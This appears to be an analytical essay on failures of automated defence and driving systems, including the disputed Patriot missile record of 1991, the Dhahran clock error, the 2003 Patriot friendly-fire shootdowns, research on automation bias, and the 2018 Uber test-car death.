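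Two documents supported the 70 per cent figure. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had filled in from telephone calls, and the officer responsible told the GAO that it was never meant to analyse performance. The other relied on a single engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached the craters after they had been filled in. In the draft, the engineer assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. The draft's photograph of a "disabled warhead" showed a fuel tank.

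Better records would have prevented much of the argument. But GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and that US commanders refused to attach portable ones for fear that these might shut the system down. In September 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Such evidence included Scud wreckage with Patriot fragments in it. This figure is not directly comparable with the Army's 59 per cent. Collins and Pinch stress that the lowest figures count only the kills someone could be confident of, and that the Patriot may have destroyed more.

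Others judged the Patriot by damage on the ground instead of counting warheads. Theodore Postol, one of the two MIT physicists, first compared the damage in Israel before and after Patriots arrived, and found slightly more afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 per cent success rate. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research corporation MITRE, drew the opposite conclusion. He told the House committee that so many Scuds had fallen near cities with so little devastation that something must have stopped them. But the committee noted that some Scuds had broken up or failed to explode when no Patriot had engaged them, so poorly built Iraqi missiles might explain the light damage.

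Israeli officials counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, whereas the Army counted a diverted warhead as a success. The Army's rule makes some sense for an air base, where a warhead that misses and lands in the desert does no harm, and the Israeli rule makes some sense for Tel Aviv, where a warhead that misses its target lands in another street. A similar problem arose in the 2026 war. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) reports that more than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel carried cluster munitions, which scattered damage over wide areas even when defenders intercepted the missiles.

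Schwarzkopf also judged the Patriot by its political effect. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of a US Army history of the war, quotes him as crediting the Patriot's success with ensuring the coalition's solidarity. Israel did stay out of the war. If the Patriot helped keep it out, it may have done so because Israelis believed that it worked, in which case the exaggerated scores would have contributed to the success.

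### What the news cameras recorded

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used the footage to judge whether each Patriot had exploded close enough to its target. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the usual height of interception moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot's fireball stayed almost still, so they could use it as a fixed point. They measured the on-screen gap between the fireball and the Scud in the first frame that showed the fireball, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved on screen between frames.

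In footage from 26 January 1991, a Patriot exploded over Riyadh behind a falling Scud, and the gap on screen was about nine times the distance the Scud moved per frame. If the Patriot exploded on or near the Scud's path, the camera angle shortened both distances by the same proportion. The Scud really moved about 70 metres per frame, so the real gap was about 630 metres. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the Scud's movement per frame. When the fireball covered the Scud, they looked for other signs, such as a bright object that continued to the ground and a flash where it landed. In all the footage, they found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed even one warhead.

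Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, told the House committee that such video would always make a good interception look like a miss. A Patriot has to explode just in front of the warhead, and the Scud has flown past the fireball by the time the camera records it. This is true, but the effect can explain a gap of only about one frame's movement, and the gaps in the clear misses averaged about ten frames' movement. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) also reported that experts considered the videos unreliable, though the GAO did not do its own technical analysis of the footage.

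Sullivan and colleagues rejected most of the criticisms. By then Lewis and Postol had scored 29 engagements, 28 as failures and one as a Scud that may have fallen outside the defended area. The Army's 59 per cent success rate would mean only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so at least one of the scores had to be wrong. However, the six reviewers had not measured the videos themselves, and one had reservations about whether the bright object was the warhead.

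Stein and Kantelis, two Raytheon engineers, and Zimmerman replied in *Response to Science & Global Security Article Technical Debate over Patriot Performance* (1999) that Lewis and Postol's tests "all but guarantee" a verdict of failure, because a Patriot could pass them only by practically disintegrating the Scud. They accepted the eight failures with extensive damage on the ground. But they said the verdicts on twelve others depended mainly on flashes, which a heavy object could produce by hitting the ground at high speed without exploding. They also cited two engagements in which the videos showed only clear misses but searchers had found Scud wreckage with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. If they are right about those two, the video method can mistake a hit for a miss.

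Part of this argument was about what the Army meant by "dud". It had reported only four duds, so Sullivan and colleagues reasoned that nearly every other warhead that reached the ground must have exploded, and that the flashes were the explosions. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army had used the word only for warheads intact enough to identify, and that others had failed to explode and left small craters.

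### Was there a fact to find?

In their chapter on the Patriot, "A Clean Kill?", Collins and Pinch conclude that "we do not have, and cannot have, a clean scientific kill". They rely on two ideas. The first, the experimenter's regress, is that nobody can be sure a test was done properly without knowing what result it should have given. The second, evidential context, is that the same result can look good or bad depending on the question it is used to answer.

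Evidential context explains much of the dispute, including how the Army and the Israelis could score the same diverted Scud differently. But people who use different criteria are asking different questions, and most of these questions have factual answers. For example, whether a particular warhead exploded on the ground does not depend on how anyone defines success. Whether Patriots kept Israel out of the war is harder to answer, because it depends on what Israel would have done without them.

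The regress does make the flashes hard to interpret. To recognise an exploding warhead on a news video, an analyst has to know how an unexploded one would look when it hit the ground. But someone could have found out by filming both at night with the same kind of camera. Lewis and Postol had suggested returning to the camera crews' locations to film calibration footage, and Sullivan and colleagues thought a study combining the videos with the Army's classified data could resolve the discrepancy. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to carry out such a study, but the Defense Department declined, saying it would add little.

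Collins and Pinch were right that nobody had a reliable score, but "cannot" is too strong. Better data would have narrowed the dispute, and even the existing data rule out the early claims. Stein and colleagues accept eight failures, so the Patriot stopped at most 36 of 44 Scuds, or 82 per cent. The true figure was probably much lower, because this calculation treats every disputed flash as harmless and every Scud missing from the videos as a success. The refusal of 1994 supports a more modest version of the STS argument, that a dispute can stay unresolved because the people who hold the evidence choose not to combine it with anyone else's.

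### The failure at Dhahran

Both sides agree that in one engagement, the Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Scud. The Scud hit a barracks there on 25 February 1991, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 98.

*Patriot Missile Defense* explains why. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The computer treated an object that appeared there as a Scud and tracked it, but lost the missile if the gate was in the wrong place.

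The computer needed the time in seconds to predict the position, but its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. In binary, one tenth is a recurring fraction, 0.000110011…, just as one third is in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The GAO does not give the stored value, but its figures fit a computer that kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest. One tenth is 838,860.8 parts out of 8,388,608 (2²³), so the computer would have kept 838,860 parts and lost 0.8 of a part, or about 0.0000000954 seconds, on every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error would have reached 0.3433 seconds, which matches the GAO's figure.

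| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns are the GAO's. The last follows from Israeli data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. If 55 metres was 20 per cent, the gate was about 275 metres wide. The system lost a Scud once the shift reached half the gate's width, after about 20 hours. After 100 hours the gate had shifted by two and a half times its own width.

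The distances assume that a Scud travels at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere in its report the GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift only about 575 metres instead of 687. But Davis put the speed of Iraq's modified Scud at 6,500 to 7,200 feet a second, or roughly 2,000 to 2,200 metres, so 687 metres is more plausible. The GAO does not explain why the error remained, since nearly all of it would have cancelled out if the computer had timed both the last detection and the next prediction by the same slow clock.

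Rounding error alone does not explain the failure at Dhahran, because more careful rounding would not have prevented it. If the computer had stored 838,861 parts, the nearest whole number, the error would have been a quarter as large. The battery could then have run for about 80 hours before losing its targets, but it had been running for more than 100.

The Army also knew about the fault. Israeli commanders had attached the data recorders that the Americans refused, and the data reached the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but it arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February, the office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The office did not specify how long was too long, although the Israeli finding of a 20 per cent shift in eight hours implied a limit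 of 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Telling crews to restart every eight hours would have removed the danger without new software.

The officials left out the number because they assumed nobody would run a battery for that long. The Army had designed the Patriot for Europe, where a battery would move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, batteries guarded fixed sites for days. As with the rental cars on the Washington state ferries, the trouble came from using a design in a setting its makers had not planned for. Jeffrey Ding, who also studied the Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, argues in *Machine Failing* that Dhahran was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix.

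Ding blames a disconnect between the soldiers and the contractors who wrote the software. The mismatch in expectations explains more than the late delivery does, because it also accounts for the vague warning. But in the GAO's account, the Army's own officials misjudged how soldiers used the Patriot, so closer contact with Raytheon might not have been enough.

Whether the clock error caused the 28 soldiers' deaths depends partly on the Patriots' disputed success rate. If Patriots stopped 70 per cent of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia, as the Army claimed in April 1992, a correct clock would probably have saved the soldiers. If the rate was as low as Lewis and Postol argue, a battery with a correct clock would probably have fired but failed to stop the Scud.

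## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile. In spring 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people. Safety engineers have studied these shootdowns closely because no single broken part explains much of what happened.

### Two shootdowns

On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado fighter-bombers were flying back to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second stayed high until it neared Ali Al Salem air base and then dived towards the runway. A US Patriot battery at Camp Doha was watching for Iraqi missiles, and its computer classified the diving aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which would have been homing in on the battery's own radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen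 aboard died instantly.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reconstructs the event from the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The aircraft's steep descent and lack of an electronic reply suggested a missile. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery sends a radio signal to an aircraft, and a device on board answers with a code. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1, but the battery could check only Mode 4. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it had no data link to its battalion headquarters, and without that link the crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The crew also had no view of the wider air traffic and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

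The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the flight, and the navigator checked the switches on the way home. The inquiry board inferred that the aircraft's IFF had lost power, which the cockpit might not have shown. The board also criticised the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world, when the Army could have narrowed them to the threats it expected in Iraq. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The board thought the computer might have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

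On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how a Patriot came to hit the F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your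 launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then forbade their crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and the Patriots did not fire again during the invasion.

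In the same campaign, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 times, or more than 4,000 flights for every missile. When friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms relative to real ones. If a Patriot mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The two aircraft that Patriots shot down come to about one flight in 20,000. A test with 500 friendly aircraft would have a 98 per cent chance of missing an error that rare. But Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody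 had fixed it.

### STAMP

An investigator could describe the Tornado's loss as a chain of events, in which the IFF lost power, the computer misread the dive and the crew fired. Nancy Leveson objects that investigators who build such chains tend to stop when they reach an operator they can blame. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints across a whole system.

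A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces a constraint through a control loop, sending commands to whatever it controls and receiving feedback on the result. It also needs a process model, which is its idea of what state the controlled system is in and how that system will respond. For instance, a driver has to keep a car on the road. The steering wheel and brakes carry the commands, the view through the windscreen provides feedback, and the driver's sense of how well the tyres grip is part of the process model. If the driver does not know that the road is icy, the car can skid off even though every part of the car works.

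Control can break down when nobody gives a necessary command, or when the command comes too early, comes too late or stops too soon. It can also break down when someone gives an unsafe command or the people below do not carry out a safe one. In STAMP, accidents most often happen when a controller's process model does not match reality.

McCarthy, who wrote the thesis at MIT under Leveson's supervision, lists four constraints for the Tornado case. Forces must identify friendly aircraft as friendly, must not launch missiles at them, must have a way to stop a missile launched by mistake, and must coordinate air and ground operations. In the Patriot crew's process model, a missile was coming at them. Their only feedback was the computer's classification and the missing IFF reply, and both supported the mistake. The Tornado's crew believed that their IFF was identifying them as friendly, and nothing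 in the cockpit indicated otherwise.

The Patriot crew's battalion headquarters normally supplied codes, threat information and a picture of the airspace, but it let the battery operate without them because nearby troops needed protection from missiles. It could have radioed the crew to narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but did not. The Tornado crew's air wing checked only Mode 4 on the ground. A British missile unit regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft, but it logged no fault that night. McCarthy cannot tell whether the unit made a mistake or never tested the Tornado.

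The two chains of command stayed separate for one more level. A land command in Kuwait was responsible for the Army's air defences, and an air command in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace. Each had liaison staff at the other, but the air command's landing procedures for Ali Al Salem did not account for where the Patriots were. The chains met only at a joint headquarters in Qatar, whose policies required neither a full set of codes nor safe corridors for returning aircraft.

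McCarthy's diagram ends there, although STAMP can also cover the organisations that design and buy equipment, which here would include Raytheon and the Army officials who set the Patriot's requirements. The engineers who wrote the Patriot's software should have received feedback from the crews who used it, but, according to Hawley, information in military procurement mostly flows the other way.

McCarthy's STAMP analysis added some new points to the RAF board's inquiry, though many of its recommendations repeat the board's. The board had already blamed training, rules, codes and routes as well as the IFF. Working upwards through the levels, McCarthy also found a weakness in the ground test. The people who load an aircraft's codes check them against the same codes, so the test can show that the equipment works but cannot reveal that someone loaded the wrong set. McCarthy therefore recommends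 an independent check, and further checks during the flight whenever a new controller takes over.

The second shootdown, which McCarthy does not analyse, may be an even better fit for STAMP. In the tactical director's process model, "ready" meant only preparing a launcher, but in the batteries' current mode it meant firing. Training might have helped the director remember this, but a design in which preparing a launcher could never fire it would have prevented the launch even if the director forgot.

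STAMP is less useful for deciding how much each flaw mattered. McCarthy recommends criteria for anti-radiation missiles that are "neither too broad nor too narrow", which is hard to dispute, but narrower criteria protect aircraft while making it more likely that a real missile will get through and kill the crew. Setting the criteria requires estimating how often each error would occur and judging how many deaths of one kind to risk to prevent the other. Leveson is wary of such estimates because analysts often treat connected failures as independent, but without any, the Army would have no basis for setting the criteria.

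### One minute of panic

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot. Hawley doubts that this would be enough. In 2004 a general asked his laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this job. Automation turns operators into monitors, who have so little to do that they lose track of the situation and lose their skills. Then they must suddenly understand a complicated event and intervene.

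He traces the trouble to a decision, made before the Patriot entered service, to base its automatic mode on Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could automate the battle because little else would be flying there and the alternative was nuclear destruction. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds in 1991. The Army was so pleased with the results that it began to rely on that mode. It also reduced its crews' training and experience.

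In 1992 Hawley warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper. By his own account, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him years later that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley claims only that psychologists can predict what kinds of error an automated system will cause, not when or how often they will occur. Like Hawley, the Army's own board criticised the training, complaining that it emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking.

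Hawley's most important conclusion is that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its formal mode. By this standard, the crew that shot down the Tornado added little human control, even though they decided to fire. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications and increased oversight of each shot. But as of 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

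### When does an accident begin?

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks for the causes earlier still. Ding argues that people who use normal accident theory and high reliability theory start too late, because they concentrate on how militaries run systems after receiving them. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made while developers were still working out the concept.

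The US military has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. First, designers who have little contact with users produce confusing controls. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it, and that the Army fielded it anyway because the money was already spent. Second, designers do not learn how soldiers will use a system, as happened at Dhahran. Third, when testers find a danger, it is too late to rework the design.

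Ding tests the theory on four cases, three of them accidents and one a success.

| Case | What happened | What Ding traces to development |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 | The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriots, 2003 | Two aircraft shot down and one near miss | Known problems in telling friend from foe remained |
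| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | A destroyer hit an oil tanker, killing 10 sailors | Designers replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own human-factors experts |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Planning software helped evacuate more than 120,000 people | Developers worked with users throughout and fixed an overload within 12 hours |

The Vincennes case is the most persuasive. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued fiercely for a display of the rate of climb. Without one, sailors had to calculate the rate during combat by comparing altitudes from different moments, which made a mistake like the Vincennes crew's more likely. The Navy reviewed the specification in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Its 153-page report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

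The Patriot case fits Ding's explanation less neatly. Ding emphasises the poor performance of Raytheon's IFF technology, but the RAF board found that the battery's equipment worked and inferred a fault in the British aircraft. The misclassification supports Ding better, because testers had already found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had fixed it. But the Army had also left the problem out of crews' training, which is the kind of lapse that high reliability theorists look for.

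Ding acknowledges that causes from all three theories often appear in the same accident. False tracks could arise when several Patriot radars followed one aircraft, and the one before the F/A-18 shootdown looks like the kind of unforeseen interaction Perrow described. The McCain's crew was exhausted and badly trained. Ding therefore looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known flaw that didn't add complexity and that better training couldn't have overcome. He also argues that bad procurement can contribute to the other causes by producing systems that are too complex or too hard for any crew to run safely.

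This second argument makes the theories hard to test against each other. If procurement made the Patriot too complex, Ding and Perrow are both right. Perrow also took design into account. He located the danger in how a system's parts connect, and Ding's own comparison of the theories lists system design among the causes in Perrow's theory. In a single report, Hawley, one of Ding's main sources, calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents, says that Patriot units were not high reliability organisations, and criticises the waterfall process.

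The choice of cases is another weakness. The waterfall process was typical of US military software, including software that never contributed to an accident, so finding it behind three accidents is weak evidence of how much it raises the risk. The Kabul airlift, the only case with a different process, is a poor comparison because its software scheduled flights for 17 days and did not identify targets under fire. A fairer test would compare accident rates among systems of similar complexity whose crews had similar training but whose developers involved users to different degrees. Ding has shown that investigators neglect an important cause, but it would take such a test to show that this cause explains accidents better than rival explanations do.

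### Experiments on automation bias

The shootdown of the Tornado is a common example of automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine gave no alert.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as "still undergoing testing". The advice was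 randomly right or wrong.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
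| Predicted rate when the AI advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the predicted rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into an error. The researchers suggest that military education may help, but they cannot show that it caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Since there were only two possible answers, many members of the public may have been guessing, which would have given them good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores,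 but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The last row of the table, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and four in nine rounds had AI advice, there would be about 524 easy rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If it does, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting good advice. The figure therefore does not show that people distrusted the AI nearly half the time.

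Neither group changed its answers much more often for the AI than for the human analyst. The cadets responded mainly to how well tested the adviser was said to be, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers for advisers described as well tested and 4.6 per cent for the others. The results may therefore reflect trust in advice generally as much as trust in machines.

The cadets could see the wings and tail, but the Patriot crew had no independent evidence that the target was an aircraft. It is doubtful that the crew were biased, if bias means ignoring contrary evidence. They believed what the Army had trained them to believe. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that if official procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves, the error belongs to the organisation. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with constantly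 accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so crews whose system is nearly always right may be more prone to them.

An experiment closer to the Patriot case would give trained crews hours of correct classifications, then a wrong one with a minute to respond, and let only some crews consult a second source. If those crews avoided the error and the others did not, a data link would be a better remedy than training crews to be more sceptical.

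### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which had been facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Rumours soon attributed the losses to a ground-based system, which would have made them look like a repeat of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

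Two days later, the Wall Street Journal cited three unnamed people familiar with initial reports as saying that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three with three missiles. The defence news site TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but thought it plausible, because larger ground-launched missiles would probably have done more damage, and everyone had survived. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* reported that Air & Space Forces Magazine had similar information from preliminary findings.

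By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) was presenting the Kuwaiti fighter's role as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire but does not name a shooter or cite any findings from the investigation. A fighter pilot most likely shot down the three aircraft, but the pilot's reason for firing is unknown.

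Other fighter crews have made similar mistakes. On 4 December 2026 a US fighter shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz (Gordon, 2026, *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*). The shooter was probably another F-16, and both were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones. The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The Navy's investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). Hawley found similar problems in the Patriot units.

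Friendly fire alone is poor evidence that automation is to blame. Comparing the danger that a Patriot and a fighter pilot pose to friendly aircraft requires knowing how often each makes a mistake in similar conditions. A safety engineer would ask many of the same questions about both, such as what the shooter's displays showed and who had said where the friendly aircraft were.

### What the engineers leave out

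McCarthy counts the presence of a friendly aircraft within a Patriot's range as a hazard, but says nobody could remove it and still carry out the mission. McCarthy takes the mission as given, whereas a just war ethicist would first ask whether it was justified. On the revisionist view, if the invasion of Iraq was unjust, the coalition had no right to send the Tornado, and better IFF would only have helped it fight an unjust war more efficiently. On Walzer's view, the airmen could fight permissibly even if their leaders were wrong to start the war. McCarthy's constraints would be the same in either case. They also protect only friendly aircraft and do not mention civilian ones, which carry no coalition codes.

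The engineers also say little about what anyone owes the dead. In her list of principles, Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety", with good practical reason, since people who fear punishment may hide what they know. Making a system safer protects future crews, but it does not settle whether the families of the dead deserve an apology, compensation or the name of whoever left a known fault in place. McCarthy refers to the Tornado by its serial number, ZG710, and does not name the two men who died in it.

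An inquiry that avoids blame can still establish who decided what, and a separate body can then judge whether anyone should be held accountable. Accountability for the 2003 deaths was uneven. The RAF board found no fault with the Patriot crew that killed the two airmen. After the F/A-18 pilot's death, the Army's board proposed reprimanding the tactical director, who had misunderstood the effect of one order. Neither McCarthy nor Hawley mentions any penalty for the officials who knew about the problems with Mode 4 but did not fix them.

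## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Like the Patriot shootdowns fifteen years earlier, it raised the question of who should answer for faults that others had left in place.

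### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and past positions.

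| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | "Other", standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternated between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still |
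| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second delay on braking began |
| about 1 | 43 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ended, a warning sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turned the wheel, which gave her control |

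Herzberg was walking across the road, so a few past positions would have shown where she was going. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions. It treated any object newly classed as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

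The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but two design rules kept it from braking hard. One rule imposed the one-second delay, which gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over. The other allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision. The software could brake at no more than 0.71 g, which would stop a car travelling at 43 mph in about 27 metres. Herzberg was about 22 metres away, so the rule left only gradual slowing. The police found that the car itself could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment might have stopped the car just short of her, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

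The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

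Vasquez could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

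### Two official answers

The NTSB names a "probable cause" without assigning blame, and in this case it was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly made because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

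Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber says cost played no part in the change, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and urged them to restore the second operator.

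Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls the board's ranking of causes inexplicable, because the board had itself explained why an operator's vigilance would fade after dozens of uneventful trips. The ranking matters because many people will read only the probable cause. But the board looked beyond one person's lapse when it decided what should change, and addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber.

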